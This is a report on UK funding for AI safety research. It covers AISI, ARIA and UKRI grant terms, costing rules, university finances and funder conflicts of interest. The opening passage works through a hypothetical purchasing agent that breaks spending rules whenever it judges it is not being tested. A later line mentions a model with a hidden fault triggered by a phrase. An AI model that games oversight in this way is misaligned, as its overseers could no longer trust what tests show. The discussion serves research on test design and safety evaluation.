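Suppose a purchasing agent earns 10 points each time it breaks a spending rule without being caught, and loses 40 points if it breaks the rule during a test. An agent that remembers passing its only test can break the rule from then on without risk. If the company erases the agent's memory after every purchase, and the agent cannot otherwise recognise a test, each purchase looks equally likely to the agent to be the test.

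If one purchase in four is a test, breaking the rule earns an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 points, so the agent does better by obeying. If one in ten is a test, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points, and the agent does better by breaking the rule. The company has to test more than one purchase in five to make obedience the better choice.

Erasing an agent's memory makes it less useful, because it cannot learn which suppliers its users prefer. The researchers want a general framework for weighing this kind of loss against safety. The framework's value will depend partly on how well developers can disguise their tests, since erasing an agent's memory will not help if the agent can tell from the wording of an order that the order is fake.

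### Failures too rare to test for

Bei Jiang, one of the two Amii researchers, studies errors so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If a model passes all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. Over a million conversations a day, a model failing at that rate could still fail 300 times a day.

Jiang plans to borrow methods from fields that deal with rare events. Flood engineers, for instance, may have to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from 30 years of records. They study how quickly floods become rarer as their height increases, then extend the pattern beyond the highest flood on record. AI researchers could similarly rate how close each answer came to being dangerous, then estimate how often an answer would be dangerous.

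This would work best for failures that are extreme versions of common mistakes. A model with a hidden fault that appears only after a particular phrase might produce no near misses, and the estimate would be far too low.

### Separating facts from claims

The best-known winner is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that tracks where information came from instead of treating everything on the web as equally reliable.

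For example, suppose half of all new drugs are safe. Users of a web forum call 60 per cent of the safe drugs safe, but also 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. A regulator calls 90 per cent of the safe drugs safe, and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. The chance that a drug is safe rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the forum's users call it safe, and to 95 per cent if the regulator does. A model that ignored the source would treat the two claims as equally strong evidence.

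Scientist AI also has one component that proposes explanations and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. This should reduce the risk of deception, but a model's readable reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

Other projects are more theoretical. Ben Van Roy at Stanford is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to the university's department of management science and engineering. John Duchi leads another Stanford team, which is studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

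### Should AI companies help to pay?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI systems or access to them, so they are helping to fund research on their own products. This could affect the research even if no company interferes openly. A researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to publish evidence that a funder's model is unsafe. The companies might also favour research that makes their products more reliable over research that gives governments a reason to delay them.

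OpenAI says its grant did not influence AISI's selection process and only allowed AISI to fund more projects that experts had already reviewed. The timing supports this, since OpenAI announced its support three months after AISI was due to make its decisions. At the average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects that AISI might otherwise have had to reject.

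Anthropic and Amazon joined the project before applications opened. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that each funder could review and score proposals by its own criteria, but it is unclear whether either company did so.

AISI had rules to keep the selection fair. It promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and research sponsors could not sit on the panel that judged proposals they had helped to write. The second rule stops AISI staff from favouring their own applicants, but it does not limit a funder's influence.

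Some members of the advisory board also have connections to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which does not necessarily give them a say in individual awards. A published list of who withdrew from which decisions would show whether any adviser took part in a decision despite a connection.

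The rules on publication are a bigger weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and the funder. It expected standard reporting rules to cover most grants and thought commercial restrictions more likely where investors had bought a share of a company. Even so, it advised researchers to clarify a funder's requirements before releasing their results. A guarantee that no funder could block or delay an academic paper would have been much stronger.

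Researchers keep the rights to their inventions but must give the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others. This could help a good safety method spread quickly. It might also give the companies free use of research that the public partly paid for, although AISI has not said whether they would qualify.

Company money probably did more good than harm in the first round. OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the fund and joined too late to have much effect on the choice of projects. The risk of harm would be greater if companies paid for most of a future round or helped to set its agenda. AISI also relies on AI companies' cooperation to test models before release, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

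Companies have made larger commitments to British government research. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. The maximum is more than 35 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, although the resources may be mostly access to models and computing rather than cash.

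### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

AISI gives no reason there, but it may have run out of money. In February the UK government described the £27 million as available for research. AISI now says it awarded over £27 million in the first round, which would leave nothing for a second unless the partners contributed more. The second round was also due to open just as AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and before the October Budget increased AISI's funding.

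Researchers are still waiting for a promised second round, as they are with the Systemic Safety Grants, which makes it hard for universities to plan around AISI funding. AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again, and some of the roughly 700 who were not shortlisted may have spent months doing so. It still expects to run other grant programmes for academics, but on that page it has not committed to a date or to alignment as the subject.

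## How ARIA, UKRI and AI Security Institute awards differ in their terms

ARIA and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can redirect a university project or end it at short notice, even if the university has done nothing wrong. UKRI can also end a grant early, but it gives researchers more freedom in how they do the work. If ARIA stops a project, it pays more towards the cost of stopping than the other two funders would.

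### Which agreement applies to whom

ARIA funds universities through grants, though people often describe it as buying research under contract. The mistake is easy to make because ARIA (2025) lists its awards in a quarterly "Procurement Pipeline" that also covers purchases such as legal advice and market data.

ARIA chooses the type of agreement based on how close the research is to practical use and whether the recipient is an "enterprise", meaning an organisation that offers goods or services on a market.

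| Recipient | Research | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| University, for its ordinary academic research | Basic or applied | Standard grant |
| Enterprise | Basic | Basic research grant |
| Enterprise | Closer to practical use | Research contract |
| Individual who is not in business | Any | Individual grant |

A company that signs a contract with ARIA works "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes" (ARIA, 2024). It may add a profit of up to 10 per cent, but must sell any resulting products to the government at a discount for a time. A university only has to offer the government a price as low as any other customer's.

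UKRI's seven research councils share one set of standard terms. They also apply to researchers who get UKRI money indirectly. RAi UK (2025), for example, applies EPSRC's terms, including any later amendments, to the projects it funds.

The best guide to AISI's terms is DSIT's *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*, a model agreement for projects that the department itself funded when AISI was part of it. Projects paid for by the other funders may have different terms. The signed agreements may also differ from the published model, which still contains a note from an official who asks whether a clause needs changing.

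### Who chooses and who supervises

ARIA's programme directors choose projects, usually through an open competition, though ARIA can also make an award directly. Its staff can use generative AI as an extra reviewer, but a person must read each proposal and make the decision.

UKRI relies on peer review and expects the researchers it funds to make reasonable efforts to review other people's proposals in return. In the Alignment Project, AISI officials rejected most applicants and a separate panel assessed the rest.

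The funders differ more in who supervises the work after the award. In ARIA's *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025), a grant to an Australian university for climate research, the programme director is also the grant manager. One person can therefore design a programme, choose a team and judge its progress. Under AISI's model agreement, the grant manager is similarly an AISI research lead. UKRI's standard terms have no equivalent post and give peer reviewers no part in supervising the work.

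An ARIA director who chose a team knows what it promised and why that mattered, but a team that disagrees with the director has few people to turn to. Under ARIA's terms, a dispute not settled within 15 working days goes to a more senior person at both ARIA and the university, not to an independent body.

### Milestones and payment

ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), UKRI's standard terms and AISI's model agreement set very different timetables:

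| | ARIA | UKRI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest start | 30 days after the agreed date | Six months after the agreed date | Three months after the agreed date |
| Progress reviews | Quarterly | No regular reviews | Monthly |
| Payment | Monthly or quarterly, in arrears | By a set schedule, with a final reconciliation | Monthly, in arrears |
| Notice to end the grant for any reason | 60 days | "Reasonable notice" | 30 working days |

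ARIA has tightened its supervision. An earlier template allowed for annual reviews (ARIA, 2023), but by October 2024 its standard letter required quarterly ones.

At each review, ARIA compares the project with agreed milestones and rates it red, amber or green. It expects many projects to be rated amber for much of their life because ambitious research is uncertain. It estimates that each quarter researchers need two to four hours for reports and about an hour for a meeting, or 12 to 20 hours a year. Complying with the financial rules may take administrators longer, since a university must provide evidence for every item over £100.

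UKRI asks for much less during a project but imposes strict penalties at the end. A university has three months to submit its final accounts. If it misses that deadline, UKRI takes back 20 per cent of what the project spent, and after six months it takes back everything it paid.

None of the three funders sets a standard length for its awards. In the same week of August 2025, ARIA offered one grant for 19 months and another for 45. UKRI will extend a project without extra money, for example after a delay in hiring. However, UKRI's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Grant Guidance* normally rules out an extension to keep someone employed until another grant begins.

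### Changes to the research

Suppose a team with a grant to verify a controller for an electricity grid decides after six months that a water network would be a better test. With an ARIA grant, they would need written permission to switch. With a UKRI grant, they would have to consult UKRI because they are changing the main question, but they could replace a researcher or move money from travel to salaries without asking. Under AISI's model agreement, the recipient may not make any changes to the funded work.

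A university cannot unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests, though both sides normally sign the new terms. AISI's department can change the scope of the work and the size of the grant without the university's signature, by giving "reasonable written notice".

ARIA can also make a project depend on a "go/no-go" milestone. In the cloud-brightening grant, it kept sole discretion to end the project at such a milestone. *How to speak about climate cooling* (2025), a grant ARIA offered University College London (UCL) three days earlier, does not include this clause, so universities may have some room to negotiate.

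UKRI has no comparable clause for redirecting the science, but it can change its standard terms at any time, and the new version normally applies to existing grants immediately. UKRI's *Terms and conditions for research grants* lists five revisions between April 2023 and October 2025. UKRI can also reduce a grant because of government decisions about its funding. For researchers with UKRI grants, a budget cut is therefore a greater risk than an imposed change to their scientific plan.

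### Inventions and royalties

Universities normally own what they invent under all three sets of terms, but ARIA limits how much they can earn from it. If a university licenses an invention to a start-up, it can take up to 10 per cent of the shares or charge a small royalty, but not both. The university must also let interested inventors negotiate for the rights before outsiders do.

Suppose researchers with an ARIA grant write a program that checks AI agents, and the university licenses it for a royalty to a start-up whose sales reach £80 million. The university cannot charge royalties on the first £50 million and can charge at most 2 per cent on the rest, even if the product has high profit margins, so it earns at most £600,000.

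If an American company had bought the start-up before it made those sales, it would owe a further 25 per cent of the royalty, or £150,000. The university would collect this and pass it to ARIA. ARIA justifies the limits on universities on the grounds that it has already paid the full cost of the research. The limits leave more of the reward for inventors and investors, which may help new companies to grow.

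UKRI sets no such limits in its standard terms, although it can keep ownership of an invention in individual cases. AISI takes no royalty, but it requires a free, permanent licence to the results for supporting other projects. The licence is broad enough to cover selling products that contain the results. An investor might hesitate to back a start-up if the government could license the same software to a competitor.

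### Publication

UKRI requires researchers to publish their results in line with normal academic practice, though its guidance allows a temporary delay while the university makes commercial arrangements.

ARIA wants 30 days' notice of a publication where practicable, and at least 48 hours in every case. This allows time to discuss a patent before publication, which can make an invention impossible to patent. ARIA has no right under this clause to stop the paper.

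AISI's model agreement allows researchers to spend grant money on publishing their results and does not require approval for a paper, but it does not guarantee a right to publish. Researchers must keep the department's confidential information secret, which could matter if AISI gave them details of an unreleased AI model.

### Lobbying and commercial work

ARIA does not let universities spend its grants on lobbying. The ban covers any work intended to influence Parliament, the government, legislation or regulation, whether university staff or outside firms do it. AISI has almost the same ban but lists many exceptions. Researchers can use AISI grants to give evidence to a parliamentary committee, respond to a relevant public consultation, or offer expert advice on government policy.

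ARIA's letter has no such list, which is a problem for AI safety researchers because their results often have implications for regulation. Suppose a team finds that a proposed safety test for AI in power stations would miss a common fault. The team could use ARIA's money to publish the finding, but ARIA might refuse to pay for a week spent trying to persuade the regulator to change the test. AISI would probably pay for that week if the team were responding to a consultation.

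The ban applies only to grant money, so a university could pay for the week from other funds. UKRI's standard terms contain no equivalent ban, and researchers on the UKRI-funded PROBabLE Futures project have submitted evidence to Parliament.

AISI also makes it a "fundamental condition" that the funded work is not an economic activity. The main reason is subsidy law, which restricts government support that gives one business an advantage over others. A university team could use the grant to develop and publish a method for monitoring AI agents. If the team also sold monitoring to a bank, it would have to make sure the grant did not subsidise that service.

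ARIA gives grants to universities on the same basis, and can stop payments or ask for money back if subsidy law requires it. For companies, ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024) relies instead on the argument that the research has no commercial application in view.

### If the funder gives up at month ten

A hypothetical two-year university project has a full cost of £480,000, or £20,000 a month. Half is for a researcher's salary and computing, and the other half is for the lead academic's time, buildings and administration. At the end of month ten, the funder abandons the project's aim and gives notice.

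The university keeps working until the notice expires. It then has to pay £12,000 to cancel a computing contract and £4,000 in redundancy pay to the researcher it hired for the project. The table assumes that UKRI gives two months' notice, since its terms do not specify a period, and that AISI had agreed to cover the full cost.

| Cost | ARIA | UKRI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten months (£200,000) | £200,000 | £160,000 | £200,000 |
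| Notice period (£20,000 a month) | £40,000 | £32,000 | About £28,000 |
| Cancelling the computing contract (£12,000) | £12,000 | Open to negotiation | No provision |
| Redundancy pay (£4,000) | £4,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | £256,000 | £192,000, plus any agreed sum | About £228,000 |

ARIA covers everything in this example on certain conditions. The university must try to reduce the cancellation cost and prove that it could not avoid the rest. ARIA pays for redundancy only if the funding letter names the researcher and the payment is a normal legal or contractual requirement. If ARIA had agreed to fund a student's whole PhD, it would also keep paying the student after the project ended.

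UKRI pays less mainly because it covers 80 per cent of the full cost, so the university would have had to pay £48,000 of the first year's costs anyway. For shared costs such as buildings, UKRI pays in proportion to the time that has passed. It excludes redundancy pay because it counts this as part of the university's general overheads.

AISI gives 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. If the researcher's contract requires three months' notice, the university has to pay the remaining salary itself. The standard terms on which AISI's agreement is based originally gave three months, which would have avoided this, but the department shortened the period.

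Of the three funders, UKRI is the least likely to abandon a project's aim, because academics choose the aim themselves in applicant-led research. ARIA has already dropped parts of Safeguarded AI, although it let existing projects run to their planned end dates.

### From call to signature

ARIA is probably the fastest of the three. It signed most of its theory grants within four months of the deadline, and it planned 104 days between opening its 2026 cybersecurity call and starting work.

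ARIA dated its offer to UCL 19 August 2025, gave the university until 22 August to accept, and set the start for 25 August. The agreement is 44 pages long, and university lawyers can rarely review that much in three days, so the two sides had presumably settled the terms beforehand.

UKRI took a median of 127 days to decide on proposals to targeted calls in 2025–26, longer than ARIA's whole cybersecurity timetable. Applicant-led proposals took even longer. A successful university then has ten working days to accept.

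AISI took at least six months after launching the Alignment Project to announce the winners, and it has not published when the agreements were signed. Under its model agreement, the department cannot release any money until the Treasury gives approval or the department waives this condition.

ARIA's shorter deadline for starting work is a disadvantage for universities that need to hire. ARIA can treat a project as in default if work has not begun within 30 days of the agreed date, unless it grants an extension. A university with a UKRI grant has six months to start, which is enough time to advertise a post and wait for the new researcher to leave another job.

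### Is tight steering justified?

The best argument for ARIA's approach is that its projects depend on one another. If the theory teams change the language engineers use to describe a power grid, the software teams have to change their tools too. If each team could refuse such changes, the parts they build might not fit together.

AI also changes quickly enough to make a two-year plan obsolete. In the month-ten example, ARIA would spend £256,000 instead of £480,000 and have £224,000 left for something more useful. UKRI would find this kind of change harder because it judges a proposal mainly before the work begins.

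Academics can object that this puts too much trust in one person's judgement. Peer reviewers also make mistakes, but a researcher rejected by one panel can apply to another. If a programme director wrongly loses faith in an idea, every team working on it may lose its funding at the same time.

Frequent reviews may also discourage difficult research. A mathematician could spend nine months on a proof with little to report, then solve the problem in the tenth. ARIA tries to allow for this by accepting amber ratings and letting teams change their approach. But researchers who know the grant can end in 60 days may choose a problem with milestones they are more likely to meet, and good candidates may prefer a more secure job.

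The risk to independence is greater at AISI. Its department can declare a default if any employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute", and can then demand repayment of the whole grant. There is no evidence that it has ever done so, but a university might worry about the clause if one of its academics found a serious flaw in the government's own safety tests. ARIA's narrower version covers money from disreputable funders but not the behaviour of every employee.

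Close control by the funder makes most sense for shared software, where teams have to fit their work together and can show progress every few months. It is harder to justify for long-term theory, and hardest for research that might embarrass the government. AISI could reduce the harm while keeping control by restoring the three months' notice and exempting honest research findings from the disrepute clause.

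## Full economic costing and university finances

The gap between a grant and the full cost of the research depends largely on how the funder treats shared costs such as buildings and administration. For the same £250,000 project, a university might receive anything from £164,000 to the full amount.

Universities have relied heavily on overseas students' fees to fill such gaps, and overseas recruitment is now well below what they expected.

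### From the accounts to a project's price

Many universities calculate full economic cost using a method called TRAC, which starts with a university's total spending for the year, as recorded in its accounts. According to UKRI's *fEC Grants Standard Terms and Conditions of Grant Guidance*, the university adds a margin for sustainability and investment, then divides the total between its departments and activities. It does this mainly by asking academics how they spend their time and measuring how much space each activity uses.

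The university then turns its shared research costs into a yearly charge per researcher. If these costs come to £44 million and it has the equivalent of 800 full-time researchers, the charge is £55,000 per researcher.

A project's full cost has three parts. Directly incurred costs arise from the project itself, and an auditor can check them item by item. Directly allocated costs are the project's estimated share of the cost of resources it shares with other projects, such as a building or a senior academic's time. Indirect costs cover services such as administration and general IT, which support the project but cannot be traced to it.

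Suppose a group wants to test ways of monitoring AI agents. It needs a researcher for 18 months, a total of six months of the lead academic's time, and £20,000 for computing and travel. The staff time adds up to two years, so at £55,000 a year the shared costs are £110,000.

| Type of cost | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Directly incurred | Researcher, 18 months | £82,500 |
| Directly incurred | Computing and travel | £20,000 |
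| Directly allocated | Lead academic, six months | £37,500 |
| Directly allocated | Estates (buildings, utilities, cleaning and security) | £24,000 |
| Indirect | Administration, general IT and similar services | £86,000 |
| Full economic cost | | £250,000 |

The total depends on estimates, so it is less exact than it looks. Ten UK institutions submitted plans to correct faults in how they produced their 2024–25 figures. Six had problems with their staff time surveys or workload models, often because too few academics had replied.

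The margin is also an estimate, meant to represent the surplus a university needs to stay financially healthy in the long term. TRAC derives it from six years of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, three of which are forecasts. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), the English regulator's yearly analysis, puts the margin at 7.3 per cent of full costs. At that rate, it would account for about £18,000 of the £250,000.

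Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education site Wonkhe, notes the criticism that universities know their own long-term costs and should report those instead of using a formula. The formula's advantage is that every university calculates the margin in the same way. But it also means that a university that forecasts higher earnings reports higher research costs, even if it spends nothing more.

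### What UKRI leaves the university to find

At its usual rate of 80 per cent, UKRI would give this project £200,000 and leave the university to find £50,000.

Money from a partner reduces this sum only slightly. If a company contributed £50,000, UKRI would pay 80 per cent of the remaining £200,000, or £160,000, and the university would still have to cover the other £40,000.

The university can also lose part of the payment for shared costs if a researcher leaves. Suppose the researcher takes a job at an AI company after nine months and the university does not find a replacement. Estates and indirect costs for the nine months of missing work would have been £41,250, of which UKRI would have paid £33,000. UKRI would deduct that £33,000, but the university would still have to heat and clean the building.

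The university's share can be considerable on large awards. In its call for an AI research lab, UKRI offered an 18-month research grant with a full cost of up to £7.5 million, of which EPSRC would pay 80 per cent and the host would have to find the rest, up to £1.5 million. Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for academics* sets the same 80 per cent rate for universities that join its projects as academic partners.

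Doctoral students are an exception. When a research grant includes a studentship, UKRI pays 100 per cent of the standard living allowance and fees. This is less generous than it first appears, because the university cannot charge estates or indirect costs for the student or claim for academics' supervision time.

### ARIA's three options

ARIA pays 100 per cent of eligible costs, so what matters is how much of the shared cost it accepts as eligible. In its guidance, ARIA (2026) gives applicants three ways to claim indirect costs:

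- a flat charge of 25 per cent of labour and 5 per cent of all other costs, with no further justification
- the organisation's own overhead rate, if ARIA approves the method and the financial data behind it
- full economic costing by a recognised method such as TRAC, with evidence for all the costs

With the flat charge, the example project would receive £120,000 for labour, £20,000 for other direct costs, £30,000 for overheads on the labour and £1,000 for overheads on the rest. The total is £171,000, which is £29,000 less than UKRI would pay.

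With full costing, the university could receive up to £250,000. ARIA's guidance sets no reduced rate for this option, but ARIA can challenge or reject any indirect cost it thinks the university has not justified. ARIA pays no profit on grants. It presumably does not count the sustainability margin as profit, since it accepts TRAC as a costing method, but the guidance is not explicit on this.

Universities that already use TRAC have a strong reason to choose full costing. The flat charge is more useful to small non-profits with low overheads and no costing department.

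### AISI's rules, scheme by scheme

AISI has no single rule for its grants. For the Alignment Project it promised to pay 100 per cent of eligible costs, but it defined those costs more narrowly than TRAC does.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also offers three options for overheads: none, 20 per cent of labour costs, or a calculated sum that AISI staff review. The second option would give the example project £24,000 for overheads and £164,000 in total. AISI encouraged applicants to choose this option by promising to process their applications much faster.

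A university that calculated its overheads could receive far more, though probably not £250,000. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that overheads could include rent, utilities, personnel and finance staff, and shared IT. But DSIT's model agreement excludes depreciation, which is part of TRAC's estates costs, and covers only payments the university actually makes. On a strict reading, the limit to actual payments also excludes the sustainability margin. If the margin came to £18,000 and depreciation to £8,000, the grant would be at most £224,000.

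AISI also wanted a full audit trail for everyone's working time, whereas UKRI accepts an estimate of the lead academic's hours. If the lead academic in the example kept no record and AISI refused to pay for that time, the flat option would yield only £119,000. On joint projects, only the host organisation could claim overheads, so a second university could charge for its researcher but not for the researcher's office.

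The Systemic Safety Grants followed EPSRC's cost guidance for universities, which normally means paying 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost. Applicants could budget for up to £200,000, but AISI's answers to their questions did not make clear whether this limit applied to the grant or to the full cost.

If the £200,000 limit applied to the grant, the example project would just fit, with £200,000 from AISI and £50,000 from the university. If it applied to the full cost, the group would have to shrink the whole project by a fifth, leaving £96,000 for labour, and AISI would pay 80 per cent of £200,000, or £160,000. The 17 university-led projects would then cost AISI at most £2.7 million, instead of £3.4 million.

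The Challenge Fund capped grants at £200,000, so a university with a £250,000 project would be at least £50,000 short, whatever overheads AISI accepted. When AISI published separate cost guidance for the fund, it called budgeting a common source of confusion.

### The same project under each rule

| Funder and method | Grant | Left for the university |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, 80% of full cost | £200,000 | £50,000 |
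| ARIA, flat charge | £171,000 | £79,000 |
| ARIA, full costing | Up to £250,000 | Possibly nothing |
| AISI Alignment Project, 20% of labour | £164,000 | £86,000 |
| AISI Alignment Project, calculated overheads | Perhaps £224,000 | Perhaps £26,000 |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grant, if the limit applied to the grant | £200,000 | £50,000 |
| AISI Challenge Fund | At most £200,000 | At least £50,000 |

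A funder that pays "100 per cent of eligible costs" can therefore give a university less money than one that pays "80 per cent of full cost". For this project, the university would receive more under ARIA's flat charge than under UKRI's rate only if estates and indirect costs were below £73,750, but they are £110,000.

The result changes when a project spends more on computing and less on people. Suppose another group needs £60,000 for one researcher for a year and £80,000 for cloud computing. TRAC charges shared costs per person, so these add only £55,000, and the full cost is £195,000. UKRI would pay £156,000, while ARIA would pay £159,000 under its flat charge. UKRI's rate also applies to the cloud bill, so the university would have to pay £16,000 of it, in addition to its share of the other costs.

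UKRI can be the more generous funder when a group buys its own equipment. For a £20,000 server that will last five years and be worth £12,000 at the end of an 18-month project, UKRI would normally pay 80 per cent of the price, or £16,000. Under its guidance, AISI would deduct the resale value, leaving £8,000. ARIA may pay only for the 18 months of the server's five-year life that fall within the project, which would be £6,000.

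A grant below full cost can still be worth accepting. Even the £164,000 from AISI would cover all £140,000 of direct costs and contribute £24,000 towards buildings and services that the university already has. The university would have more cash than if it paid the same people without a grant. But if most of its grants worked like this, it would eventually struggle to repair its buildings.

A fixed limit on funding can also create a conflict of interest between academics and their university. If a funder paid full costs up to £200,000, a project with the same balance of spending as the example would have £112,000 for staff, computing and travel, and the other £88,000 would go to shared costs. If overheads were instead set at 20 per cent of labour costs, the group could spend about £171,000 directly on the research. The lead academic might well prefer the lower overheads, while the finance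 director would prefer full costs.

### How much of the cost universities recover

In 2024–25, research cost universities in England and Northern Ireland £16.4 billion and brought in £10.9 billion, which covered 66.6 per cent of the full cost and left a deficit of £5.5 billion. Across the UK, the recovery rate was 67.0 per cent and the deficit was £6.3 billion.

These figures cover all subjects, since the national analysis does not separate AI or computer science. Recovery differs greatly between sponsors:

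| Source of research money, England and Northern Ireland | Full cost | Income | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other government departments | £1,955m | £1,531m | 78.3% |
| Industry and other sponsors | £1,780m | £1,362m | 76.5% |
| Research councils | £3,644m | £2,544m | 69.8% |
| UK charities | £2,107m | £1,175m | 55.8% |
| European Union bodies | £536m | £299m | 55.7% |
| Training of research students | £3,151m | £1,392m | 44.2% |
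| Universities' own projects | £3,260m | £541m | 16.6% |
| Block grant for research | | £2,102m | |

Without the block grant, the deficit would have been £7.6 billion. The grant hardly changed from the previous year, while the cost of research rose by about 3.5 per cent.

The research councils' rate is about ten percentage points below the 80 per cent that UKRI says it usually pays. This is probably partly because UKRI pays for the time and prices in the original budget, whereas TRAC measures what the research actually cost. If the lead academic in the example worked nine months on the project instead of six, the cost would rise but the grant would not. UKRI adjusts for inflation using an economy-wide forecast, so the university also loses money if its salaries or energy bills rise faster than that.

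Government departments paid a larger share than the councils did. AISI's grants belong in the departments' group and ARIA's may too, but their AI safety schemes are a tiny part of the £1.5 billion, so the average is weak evidence of the share either funder pays.

Doctoral training has the lowest recovery rate of any externally sponsored research. It cost almost £40,000 per full-time student in 2024–25 and brought in less than £18,000. A four-year PhD at that rate would cost about £159,000, less than the roughly £200,000 per student that UKRI, partners and universities together put into the 2018 AI centres.

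Recovery is well below its peak of 77.8 per cent in 2010–11. It rose by 0.8 percentage points in the latest year, but the regulator estimates that 0.6 points of that rise came from a change in how TRAC divides the sustainability margin.

Universities' accounts for 2024–25 show a surplus of £1.4 billion across all activities. This becomes a TRAC deficit of £2.1 billion only after adding the £3.5 billion margin, so the deficit is not a cash loss. Removing the margin from research costs, at the average rate of 7.3 per cent, would still leave research with a deficit of about £4.3 billion.

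### The fees that fill the gap

The largest subsidy comes from teaching that the government does not fund, mainly courses for overseas students. This teaching recovered 147 per cent of its cost and produced a surplus of £3.6 billion. Publicly funded teaching had a deficit of £1.7 billion, which left about £1.9 billion of the surplus for research and everything else, roughly a third of the research deficit.

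This source of money is now less secure. Hürriyet Daily News' *English universities struggle with foreign student dropoff* reports that in early December 2026 the Office for Students warned of a £1.4 billion drop in English higher education's expected income. The sum equals almost two-fifths of the previous surplus, although some of it is growth that universities had forecast but never achieved.

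An overseas student needs a confirmation of acceptance from a university before applying for a visa. Wonkhe's *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability* (2026) reports that universities issued 7.9 per cent fewer confirmations for undergraduates and 18.9 per cent fewer for postgraduates. The fall in enrolment could be larger, because not everyone with a confirmation arrives.

The large research-intensive universities did better than most. They issued 6.7 per cent more undergraduate confirmations, about twice the growth they had forecast, and recruited more British students than planned. Large teaching universities issued 37.2 per cent fewer postgraduate confirmations. Safety researchers at a teaching university may therefore find it harder to get institutional support than researchers with the same grant at a research-intensive one.

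Not all research-intensive universities are secure, though. In May, Times Higher Education's *Two-fifths of universities expect deficits amid student downturn* (2026) reported signs of recovery at smaller and specialist institutions but decline at some of the larger research-intensive ones. One autumn of good recruitment might not reverse the decline.

In 2024–25, 35.8 per cent of English institutions had a deficit. The Office for Students' *OfS warns against persistent over-optimism* gives a forecast of 42.7 per cent for 2025–26. By December the regulator had "acute financial concerns", its second most serious category, about 15 universities and "actual financial concerns" about another 58 universities and colleges, according to This Day's *UK Varsities Face £1.4bn Funding Shortfall* (2026).

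Many universities have responded by cutting jobs. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again* (2026) links a year of job cuts and reorganisation to a 47 per cent rise in restructuring costs, from £166 million to £243 million. The national figures do not show which departments lost staff, so it is unclear how badly the cuts affected computer science or mathematics.

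Job cuts can harm a project even if its researcher keeps their post. A department with fewer lecturers may ask the lead academic to teach more, and a smaller research office may take longer to check a budget or an agreement. ARIA and AISI expect frequent reports and evidence of spending, so their projects depend especially on the research office.

### Would fuller payment mean fewer grants?

UKRI's guidance, updated in May 2026, keeps its standard rate at 80 per cent. UKRI now treats single items costing up to £25,000 as consumables, up from £10,000 in earlier guidance. This may simplify a budget, but UKRI pays 80 per cent of most costs whether they are classed as consumables or equipment. The actual recovery rate on research council grants rose from 68.0 to 69.8 per cent in 2024–25, though the change in TRAC's method may explain part of the increase.

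The main argument against paying more is that a fixed budget would then support fewer projects. With £10 million, UKRI can fund 50 projects like the example at £200,000 each, but only 40 if it pays the full £250,000.

But the 50 projects also cost universities £2.5 million. If UKRI paid the full cost, universities would save that money and could fund another ten projects with it. If they did, the total amount of research would stay the same, but universities would choose a fifth of it instead of UKRI.

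In practice, many universities would probably use the savings to reduce their deficits, and the amount of research would fall. The 40 projects would be more secure because none would rely on a subsidy from student fees. Funding 40 projects might be better than funding 50 if universities could no longer afford their share of the costs and started turning down grants or neglecting the buildings and services that researchers need.

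For a small field such as AI safety, the number of grants matters as well as how much of each project's cost they cover. A panel with ten fewer awards to make might drop the unfamiliar proposals first. But a university that expects to lose £50,000 on each grant has little reason to encourage a new group to apply.

Unless its budget grew, UKRI could pay a larger share of each project's full economic cost only by funding less research. Raising the share that universities recover from the research councils to 80 per cent would have cost another £371 million in 2024–25 in England and Northern Ireland alone. That is more than the £292 million EPSRC has for applicant-led research across the whole UK in 2026–27.

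## Whether the money favours assurance and security over alignment research

British funders and their partners have announced about £243 million for the main AI safety schemes described so far. Roughly 12 per cent of it is for alignment research and 71 per cent for assurance and security.

These shares depend on how one sorts the projects, and a small share does not prove that funders prefer other subjects. If a tenth of applicants proposed alignment research and won a tenth of the money, the funding would match the applications. If half the applicants proposed it and won a tenth, either their proposals were weaker or the funders preferred other subjects.

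### A sorting rule

Researchers use the word "alignment" loosely. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), they often treat it as a formal property to verify, and use benchmarks and simulated attacks as stand-ins for the values they care about. It is therefore safer to sort projects by what would change if they succeeded than by whether they are described as "alignment".

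| Category | What a successful project would do |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Shape, predict or reveal what an AI system is trying to do |
| Assurance | Show that a system meets a requirement somebody has already stated |
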